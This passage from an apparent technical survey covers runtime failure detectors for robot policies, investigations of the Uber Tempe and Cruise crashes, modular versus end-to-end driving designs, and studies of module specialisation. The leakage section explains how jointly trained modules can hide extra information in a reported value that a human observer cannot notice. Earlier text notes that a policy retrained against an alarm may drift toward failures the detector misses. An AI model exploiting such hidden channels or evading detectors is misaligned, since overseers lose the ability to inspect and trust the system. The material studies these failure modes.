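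A detector that reads a world model doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it might transfer from one policy to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. A detector trained on runs of the policy π0.5 scored 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT scored only 0.56 on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes that ACT does not. If π0.5 fails to pick up a toy lion, it may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT may treat the missed lion as a failure. An engineer who updates a robot's policy would therefore have to test the detector again.

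### Detection without a world model

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a detector called FIPER that makes no forecasts of the world. It combines two signs of trouble. One is unfamiliar images. A small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and its copies get worse on images unlike those. The other is indecision. FIPER samples many actions from the policy, sorts them into small regions of space and computes their entropy:

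$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in region $c$. A policy that could pass an obstacle on either side might put half its samples in each of two regions, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If its samples spread evenly over eight regions, the entropy is 3 bits and the policy probably has no clear plan.

FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high. On five tasks, two of them with real robots, it caught 92% of failures and let 65% of successful runs finish without an alarm. Its average accuracy over failures and successes was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), a newer method that also has no world model, reached 79% on a different set of tasks using a similar procedure.

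The surgical detector produced far fewer false alarms than FIPER, but the tests differed too much to attribute this to its world model. Römer and colleagues deliberately changed the objects and their positions in most of their test runs, and many of FIPER's false alarms may have come from changes that the policy could handle. In the surgical study, the world-model score beat logpZO by 95.6% to 61.9% with the wrist camera, but the two were about equal with the fixed camera.

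### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 10 of them fail. A detector that catches 90% of failures raises 9 true alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 normal runs. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15.$$

About 85% of the alarms are false, even though the detector works as specified. For half of them to be real, an engineer would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.9% without missing more failures. Conformal calibration at that rate needs at least 109 normal runs, more than any of these studies used for a single task.

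This problem can be hard to see in trials because so many of the runs fail. In the surgical study, 306 of the 308 wrist-camera alarms were real, but four-fifths of the test runs failed. If only 1% of runs failed, the same detector would raise about 10 true alarms and 25 false ones per 1,000 runs. FIPER would raise about 9 true alarms and 350 false ones, although its false-alarm rate might be lower in a less varied workplace.

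Whether this is acceptable depends on how much effort each alarm requires and how valuable an early warning is. Römer and colleagues point out that a warehouse may have to send someone to check every alarm triggered by a harmless misplaced object. During surgery, an early warning may justify many false alarms.

### When new runs differ from the old ones

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new normal run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new run has to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs.

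Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method violates this assumption. They say a threshold can become out of date when the environment or the operator's behaviour changes, hardware wears or sensors drift. Their results also show that a small calibration set can be unreliable. Random scores should have flagged roughly 15% of normal runs, but they flagged 45%. Ward and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the small number of runs.

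FIPER departs from the assumption in two ways. Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train the image detector and set its threshold, so scores on those runs may be lower than on new ones. They also tested on altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. With a type of threshold that has a guarantee, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs, compared with targets between 1% and 10%. With the threshold used for the main results, which has no such guarantee, it flagged 35%.

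In Foresight, the predictor's training data included the calibration runs. Zhang and colleagues also tried false-alarm targets from 2% to 90% and kept the one with the best average accuracy over failures and successes. Those accuracies are therefore for the detector's most favourable setting, but the AUROC scores are not affected by this choice. The surgical study kept its calibration runs separate from both training and testing. Its false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% over four trainings of the world model, close to the 5% target.

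Using the detector can also break the assumption that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. Wan and colleagues note that a policy retrained to avoid alarms will produce different runs, and may shift towards failures that the detector misses. The assumption can also break when an agent revises its world model after a mismatch, because the scores used to set the threshold came from the old model. Engineers can recalibrate continuously, but the guarantee then holds only in the long run.

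### What a deviation cannot show

A deviation detector misses harm that the world model predicted correctly. If the robot pushes a box into a walkway exactly as planned, the deviation is zero, and only a critic can flag the harm.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a similar gap in Sentinel, a monitor without a world model. One part of Sentinel compares the actions a policy plans now with those it planned a moment earlier. This catches erratic behaviour but can miss a policy that consistently puts an object in the wrong place, so a second part uses a vision–language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Together they caught over 97% of failures. The second part was slow, with GPT-4o taking 14 seconds on average to respond.

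Perception can also miss a hazard both before and after an action. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot with an ordinary colour camera, which can't measure temperature. If a pan overheats without changing its appearance, the predicted and observed states can match perfectly. The camera can see a spill once it happens, but if it can't show beforehand whether a bottle is full, the deviation appears too late to prevent the spill.

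A latent state may omit a hazard even when the camera records it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies a ball moving through a maze with a clearly visible block. When the researchers divided the planner's latent space into small cells, almost every safe move shared a cell with a hazardous one. With a separate latent state trained for safety, fewer than half of the safe moves did.

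A forecast-based detector can also miss problems that exist from the start, because its forecast begins from the abnormal state. Huang and colleagues placed a needle outside its usual starting positions. With the fixed camera, their detector caught 3 of 20 failures, while logpZO, which evaluates each moment separately, caught 19. Counting an alarm from either detector increased overall detection with that camera from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms on the 80 successful runs.

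Slow drift is hard to detect because each deviation is small. If wear makes the warehouse robot's pushes fall short by an extra 0.2 cm each week, a detector with a 10 cm threshold won't trigger for almost a year. If engineers keep retraining the world model on recent runs, its forecasts will come to include the drift, and the detector may never trigger. Adding up small deviations over many runs would help. Within a single run, though, Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores from the start detected failures late, mostly because failed runs last longer.

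Conversely, a large deviation may be harmless. Ward and colleagues warn that a change in background colour could set off their detector. Averaging over several steps removes brief noise, but not the effect of a lasting change such as a repainted wall.

### Finding the cause

The surgical detector outputs the same kind of score for a slipped needle, blood on the lens and an arm that doesn't move as commanded. A person who sees only the alarm doesn't know which part of the system to fix.

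The 35 cm gap in the warehouse was ambiguous in the same way, and an equation makes the problem precise. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the true positions of the box before and after the push, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the errors perception makes in measuring them. The world model predicts a position of $x + e + 40$, and perception then reports $x' + e'$. The difference is

$$(x' + e') - (x + e + 40) = (x' - x - 40) + (e' - e) = -35.$$

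Any two bracketed terms that add up to −35 give the same deviation. Even if perception made no error, the world model may always have been wrong about boxes like this one, or the world may have changed because someone laid a rubber mat that morning.

Further tests can separate these explanations:

| Test | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the box's position with a laser | 40 cm | Perception is wrong |
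| | 5 cm | The push really fell short |
| Put the box back and repeat the push | It moves 40 cm | Something temporary, such as a slip |
| | It moves 5 cm | A lasting cause |
| Push a familiar box in the same place | It moves 40 cm | The first box is unusual |
| | It moves 5 cm | The arm or the floor has changed |
| Run another perception module on the saved images | It reports 40 cm | One of the perception modules is wrong |
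| | It reports 5 cm | The push probably fell short |
| Run another world model on the same push | It predicts 5 cm | The original world model is probably wrong |
| | It predicts 40 cm | Both models lack the cause |

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. The surgical robot's two cameras shared an image encoder, so a fault in the encoder could have affected both. Using both cameras raised detection only from 95.6% to 96.2%. A laser or a force sensor would give more independent evidence about the box.

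Repeating an action can show whether a disturbance is temporary or lasting, but it may not be safe. A warehouse robot can push a box again, but a surgical robot that has just torn tissue should not repeat the movement. The first attempt may also have changed the situation, for instance by moving the box off a ridge in the floor.

An advantage of factored agents is that an engineer can swap modules using recorded data, without physical risk. But the modules have to use the same representation. An engineer can replace a perception module in minutes if it outputs a position in centimetres. If it outputs 192 learned numbers, a replacement trained separately will use those numbers differently, and the old world model won't work with it. The engineer would then have to retrain the world model too, and couldn't tell which of the two changes had removed the deviation.

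## What driving systems in use have shown

Automated cars are factored agents that companies have run on public roads for years. In a typical design, one module detects and classifies objects, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. Investigators have published detailed accounts of two serious crashes involving these cars, and in both they could trace an error from one module to the next.

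### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

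The car's perception module combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction module then forecast a path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it normally expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the forecast was that it would stay still. (This module forecast only what other road users would do, not the effects of the car's own actions, so it did only part of a world model's job.)

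Whenever an object's class changed, the prediction module ignored its earlier positions. The recorded data show how this affected the forecasts:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
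| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The module couldn't calculate which way the woman was moving from a single position. When a classification lasted long enough to provide a second position, the module combined it with the goal assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and forecast that she would travel along the left lane. No forecast put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, although she was walking towards that path the whole time.

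The car never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because its design did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed, but only while her classification stayed the same.

These forecasts were repeatedly wrong, which is the kind of error a deviation detector is meant to detect. But the detector would have had to treat the "vehicle", the "other" and the "bicycle" as one object with a continuous history, and the prediction module discarded that history each time the classification changed.

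#### One second without braking

When the woman was partly in the car's lane, the planner prepared to steer around her on the right, based on a forecast that she would stay still. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, although the system did not alert her. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

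After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Stopping from 43 mph (19.3 m/s) at the system's limit takes at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}.$$

So the system couldn't have stopped the car in time even without the delay. Braking immediately would have reduced the force of the impact, but the design didn't allow hard braking for that purpose. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

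#### A readable record that nobody used in time

The separate modules let investigators establish that the sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, that the system kept reclassifying her, and that each change discarded the information needed to predict her path. The car had reported no sensor or system failures. Much of the fault lay in a rule for what the prediction module should do when the perception module reclassified an object. An engineer could have tested both modules separately and missed this fault, which fits Vendrov's argument that the dangerous properties come from interactions between modules.

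The record also made the faults easy to fix. Uber changed the prediction module to keep an object's earlier positions and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber made the changes knowing about this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the car would handle a different one.

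None of this prevented the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Someone could also have found the missing crossing goal much earlier, because Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

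The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. An independent check can therefore be valuable even if it's much simpler than the system it checks, but adding one can be difficult. The two companies considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. They solved both problems after the crash.

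### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published a redacted version of its review. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from this review and a law firm's accompanying report.

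The error passed through the system in four steps:

1. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that supported collision detection could see only the woman's raised leg. The tracking data therefore gave the wrong position for her, according to a passage of the review quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was...* (2024).
2. The collision detection module used this position and classified the crash as a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.
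3. This classification led the module to choose pulling over instead of staying still.
4. The car's map failed to show that it was already in the outermost lane, which contributed to the decision to move.

The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Cruise's remote staff connected while the car was pulling over, and Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

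The car could have dragged her up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her leg made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and a diagnostic misclassified this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Stopping was still the right response. A deviation detector doesn't have to identify the cause of a problem if the same response is safe for all the likely causes.

#### Where the fault began

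Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) locates the defect in the collision detection module. The company updated that module and said that a car with the new software would have stayed still. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision, so road testing alone could easily have missed the fault.

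Koopman finds problems much earlier in the timeline. The system's own forecasts for the pedestrian and the other car were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, but the system didn't consider collisions between other road users. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided her completely, but the car sped up slightly. In its summary of the findings, Cruise says its car "unavoidably struck her".

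Both accounts rely on Exponent's review, so they disagree more about what the modules should have done than about what they did, and a readable record can't settle that. Outsiders also depend on the company for access to the record. Koopman warns that parts of the review are heavily redacted and recommends assuming that the published material presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

### Waymo's present system

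Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since moved from the kind of design Uber used to a few large models. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), having many specialised modules led to "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems built from one underlying model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates situations for training and testing it, and the Critic reviews how it drove. For each, Waymo first trains a large version and then uses it to teach a smaller, faster one. The Driver and the systems around it contain these parts:

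| Part | Job | Closest standard part |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor Fusion Encoder | Quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data | Perception module |
| Driving VLM | Interprets unusual scenes more slowly, such as a burning vehicle ahead | Perception module |
| World Decoder | Predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car | World model and planner |
| Onboard validation layer | Checks each proposed path | Checking critic |
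| Simulator | Generates traffic and sensor data away from the road | World model, used for training and testing |
| Critic | Finds bad driving in recorded and simulated trips | Critic, used after the event |

The "VLM" here is a vision–language model trained using Google's Gemini. Waymo (2026) later introduced a more powerful generative model for the Simulator, which can continue a real recorded event with generated camera and lidar images.

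Waymo trains the encoders and the decoder jointly, so an error in the final path can change what perception learns. The parts exchange learned vectors but also produce structured descriptions of the scene, such as lists of objects and maps of the road. Waymo uses these descriptions to check the Driver, run simulations efficiently and give the Critic something verifiable to grade.

Engineers can therefore test whether perception has listed every pedestrian in a scene. But they can't assume the list contains everything the decoder uses, because the learned vectors may carry other information. Waymo deliberately allowed for this. Its co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient to drive well. The extra information may improve the driving, but it means the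 readable list explains less of what the car did. Joint training could also make the parts less distinct from each other.

The validation layer checks proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says the World Decoder supplies both the paths and signals for validating them. If the decoder predicted that a pedestrian would stay still, as Uber's software did, a check that relied on the same prediction could approve a dangerous path. Waymo doesn't explain in these posts how much the layer relies on those signals.

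Waymo says the Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework", but the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same model. A gap in that model could cause a common-mode failure, in which the Driver makes a mistake on the road, the Simulator leaves out the situation and the Critic overlooks the mistake. Rider feedback and human review should catch some of these cases.

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers in the areas where it operates. This is strong evidence that a partly factored system can work well in practice, but it doesn't show that the separate modules are the reason, since the cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps.

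### The case for end-to-end networks

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that instead use a neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several weaknesses of conventional modular systems that favor this approach: errors compound from one module to the next, the interfaces lose information, and each module trains for its own objective instead of for good driving.

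*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) uses the example of a ball on the road to show how a modular system can lose information. A modular car can treat the ball as a ball only if engineers have included balls among the objects its perception module can report, whereas an end-to-end network can learn which visual patterns matter.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, made a related case in an October 2025 post, reproduced in *Introduction: A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He argued that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined and that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down as rules. For example, it would be hard to specify how long a car should wait behind a stopped van before crossing into the opposite lane. He also conceded the main point made by supporters of the modular approach, saying Tesla had used that approach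 because it was "so much easier to debug".

The crashes provide evidence both for and against separate modules. In Tempe, a hand-written rule discarded useful information about the woman's movement at the interface between perception and prediction, and a jointly trained network would not need such a rule. But investigators could find the rule and Uber could replace it. If a single network had learned to ignore people who cross away from crosswalks, engineers would have had to discover this through further tests, and retraining might have changed other behaviour too.

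Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His claim deserves some weight because Waymo has tried such systems, but neither the interview nor the accompanying blog post includes test results. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

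#### How different the designs are

"End-to-end" can refer to how engineers train a system or to how they build it. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov uses the term in the first sense and says a system with modules can still learn end-to-end. Understanding AI concludes that both sides exaggerate their differences. Waymo's Driver has three jointly trained parts, while Wayve's supposedly single model includes a "safety expert sub-system" that the public knows little about. So the companies may disagree mostly about how many parts to use and what should pass between them.

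*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls the best way to integrate modules an open question, and points to PARA-Drive, a system that runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) examined UniAD, a jointly trained modular system, and argues that the planner needs rich information from perception but doesn't always need the prediction modules to run in strict sequence. Some modules improved accuracy too little to justify their extra computation.

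An end-to-end network can be made more interpretable without making it drive worse. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) made such a network easier to interpret by having it learn more varied internal features. The network also committed notably fewer infractions in a driving simulator. Motional, another self-driving company, worked with MIT researchers on CW-Net, a tool for interpreting networks that are already black boxes. Engineers who want to inspect a driving system therefore have options besides dividing it into modules.

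#### What a fair comparison would need

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, says that the field lacks comprehensive direct comparisons and standard benchmarks. He proposes twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing between end-to-end and modular designs, and reports that his method gave a correct or partly correct answer for seven of ten published systems. He counts an answer as correct if it matches what the designers chose, so the test can't show whether they chose well.

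Crash investigators can explain how a modular car failed, but not whether the same car with a single network would have avoided the collision or crashed in other situations instead. Comparing fleets doesn't isolate the effect of modular design either. Tesla relies on cameras alone, for example, while Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, so a difference in their crash rates could come from the sensors.

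A fair test would give both designs the same car, sensors and training data. It would need a simulator in which other road users react when the car brakes or swerves, since they can't in a recorded drive, and enough rare situations to reveal faults like Cruise's. Engineers would also have to measure how long it takes to find and fix a fault in each design, because crash rates alone would leave out the main advantage claimed for modules.

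## Experiments on whether modules keep to their assigned functions

Investigators could trace the Tempe crash from one module to the next because each of Uber's modules did roughly the job its name suggests. When engineers train modules together, as Waymo now does, the modules may not keep to their assigned jobs. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in small networks and in systems that answer questions about images or text, because they can work out what each part of these systems should output. Few of these systems are agents, so the results are better evidence of how modules can go wrong than of how often they do in robots or cars.

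### Separate wiring

Béna and Goodman built a network from two modules and gave each an image of one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). This task suits a division of labour very well because each module can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other module, the parity of the other digit.

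They then varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. For this network, the standard measure of structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

The modularity measure $Q$ is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear. With 25 neurons in each module, there are 625 possible connections between modules in each direction. At $Q = 0.4$, which usually counts as very modular, about 69 remain in each direction.

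Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained probes to read each digit from each module, removed one module to see which digit became harder to read, and checked how much a module's state changed when only one digit changed. All three measures similarly showed that specialisation was still weak above $Q = 0.4$ and rose sharply only when almost no connections were left.

When both modules could see both digits, they divided the work only if each was too small to recognise both. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because one digit then revealed the other. A warehouse robot whose arm nearly always touches the box could have the same problem, since the box's position can be inferred from the arm's.

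Specialisation also changed during a single run. Modules with many connections between them lost much of their specialisation as soon as they exchanged information. When only one digit was visible, both modules worked on it. A module tested at one moment may therefore be doing something different a few steps later.

These networks learned from one shared error signal. Modules with their own training targets have a stronger reason to stay separate.

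### Neurons, weights and directions

Whether a network is modular also depends on which parts a researcher compares. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber compared individual weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons. They argued that neurons can act as wires, carrying signals for several functions while different weights do the computing for each.

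Their method freezes the weights of a trained network, then learns a mask that keeps the weights needed for one function and switches off the rest. In one experiment, a recurrent network had to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 2% but accuracy on the second stayed at 100%, because the network had learned addition twice, in separate places.

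Csordás and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks tend to use different weights for different functions but don't reuse the same weights when a function comes up again. Whether weights were shared depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what was being computed. Such duplication can make an agent harder to repair, because correcting a faulty forecast in the world model would not correct a second copy of it in the policy.

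Functions can also be separate when every neuron takes part in both. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of a box's position and its weight, and another holds the difference:

$$n_1 = x + w, \qquad n_2 = x - w.$$

Removing either neuron damages both the position and the weight. But the position is half the sum of the two neurons' activations, $x = (n_1+n_2)/2$, and the weight is half their difference. An engineer who works with these combinations can remove one quantity and leave the other intact.

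*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* looks for such combinations in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. For two tasks with nothing in common, it searches for two parts such that removing each one harms only its own task. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. A higher score means a cleaner separation, and the two kinds of network differ in the formula each neuron applies to its input:

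| How the method chooses the parts | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the coordinates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear change of coordinates | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's subspaces form two partly separate modules, although its neurons form none. The study finds similar subspaces for content and style in pretrained image models, and for grammar and meaning in pretrained language models. However, it tested these by looking up similar examples rather than by removing anything, so they are weaker evidence that the models compute content separately from style, or grammar separately from meaning.

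An engineer could use this method to look for modules in a monolithic agent, but would have to name the two functions first. The search is also sensitive to settings such as the maximum size of each subspace.

### Learning to divide the work

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) used about 20,000 small models to test whether training divides work sensibly among modules when the architecture allows it. Each task consisted of between 2 and 32 rules, and a signal in the input showed which rule applied. The modular systems had one module per rule, so a perfect division was always possible.

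The researchers compared four designs: a monolithic network, a modular system that learned which module to use from the whole input, one that learned this from the rule signal alone, and one in which the researchers themselves assigned one module to each rule. The last design performed best in most comparisons. The system that learned from the whole input generally beat the monolithic network, but often only by a small margin.

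Learning the assignment often led to collapse, where some modules were hardly used and others covered several rules. Collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, and showing the system only the rule signal reduced collapse but didn't eliminate it. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks can represent the perfect division of rules among modules, but that end-to-end training doesn't find it.

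The modules in these experiments were interchangeable, whereas a perception module and a critic have different inputs and outputs, so their functions are unlikely to get completely mixed up. Smaller duties can still end up in the wrong module, as when the robot's avoidance of firm pushes was encoded in a false forecast. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear networks, concludes that a modular design guarantees that the parts can be combined, but not that they specialise.

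### Modules named after operations

Subramanian and colleagues measured how often modules failed to do their assigned jobs, as when their "find" module missed a dog because it was also filtering by colour. Experts marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples. The faithfulness score is F1, which is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that a separate detector had drawn.

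| Version of the network | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable network without modules | 71.7% | |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that can't see the image | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words read in isolation | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained on labelled objects first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
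| Small counting module with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module could do the earlier modules' work itself because it received image features as well as their output. In one case, "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, but the counting module still produced the correct answer, three. Restricting the counting module to adding up the probabilities improved the earlier modules, because a sum has no trainable parameters and can be right only if they output suitable probabilities.

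In the phrase "red car", the network's representation of "car" may already include the colour, so the "find" module can learn to look for red cars and leave the "filter" module with nothing to do. The researchers also prevented this by blanking out the words a module wasn't supposed to use, so that "find" read "car" without "red".

With all these changes, faithfulness rose from 0.11 to 0.47, still far below 0.89, and accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Faithfulness also varied a lot between objects. The "find" module scored 0.71 for dogs, which were common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins. An agent's perception module might likewise be reliable for boxes and poor for the rare hazards that an inspector cares most about.

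Subramanian and colleagues found a better trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy in a similar network that answers questions about text. Training some modules on their own targets cut the faithfulness error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. But faithfulness also depended on having a module for every step. Without modules for sorting and comparing, the error was 8.4, because the "find" module had to do their work too, such as picking out the longest touchdown in a football report.

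In a version trained without example programs, one module could skip the other steps and answer from the text, much as LeCun's reactive policy skips the world model. Removing this shortcut reduced the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

More faithful modules helped the network generalise to new questions on text, but on images the least faithful version tended to generalise best. In the text experiment, a network trained on questions about maximums scored 32.3 on questions about minimums without supervision of its modules and 78.3 with it.

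*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) reviews another way to check modules, by rearranging them. If each module does its own job, it should still work in a new combination. One design failed on new combinations of familiar operations even when researchers supplied the correct program, while another handled nearly all of them. A third design avoids the problem by using fixed code for most operations. Its steps do what their names describe, but someone has to write any new operation by hand.

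### Leakage

Suppose a robot's perception module reports the probability of an obstacle, and the planner stops the robot if that probability is above 0.5 and the obstacle is close. The planner would also benefit from knowing whether the floor is wet, but the perception module has no output for that. If the two modules are trained together, the perception module can learn to report 0.90 when the floor is dry and 0.91 when it is wet, and the planner can learn to slow down earlier at 0.91.

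A person watching the screen sees an obstacle probability of about 90% either way. Perception detects obstacles as well as before, so testing its accuracy doesn't reveal the extra message. The message fits because a probability with two decimal places can take 101 values, enough for about 6.7 bits, while "obstacle" or "no obstacle" needs only one bit.

Researchers have studied leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named concepts from an input and then predict the answer from those concepts. The Pong agents that ignored the ball used a similar design. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only images of other digits, so the correct answer was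 always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to decide from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even.

The true concepts contain no information about that, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score depends on how far an image is from what the network would classify as a 4, and that distance carries information about the image's shape, which the second network learned to use.

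Joint training can make leakage much worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concepts must have carried information about the third number.

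#### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a reported concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. If $\hat c_i$ is the reported concept, $c_i$ the true one and $y$ the answer, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

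Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In one example, every scene contains an obstacle, and the right action depends only on whether the floor is wet, which it is half the time. The true concept "obstacle" is the same in every scene, so it gives no information about the action and $I(c_i,y)=0$. The reported value, 0.90 or 0.91, determines the action, so $I(\hat c_i,y)=H(y)=1$ bit. The score is therefore 1, the maximum. A companion score measures how much information the reported concepts carry about one another.

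In one test, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted the concepts and the final answer with about 99% accuracy. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model did as well as a network trained on the true concepts, but the other did 30 percentage points worse because it had relied on leaked information. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost after this replacement.

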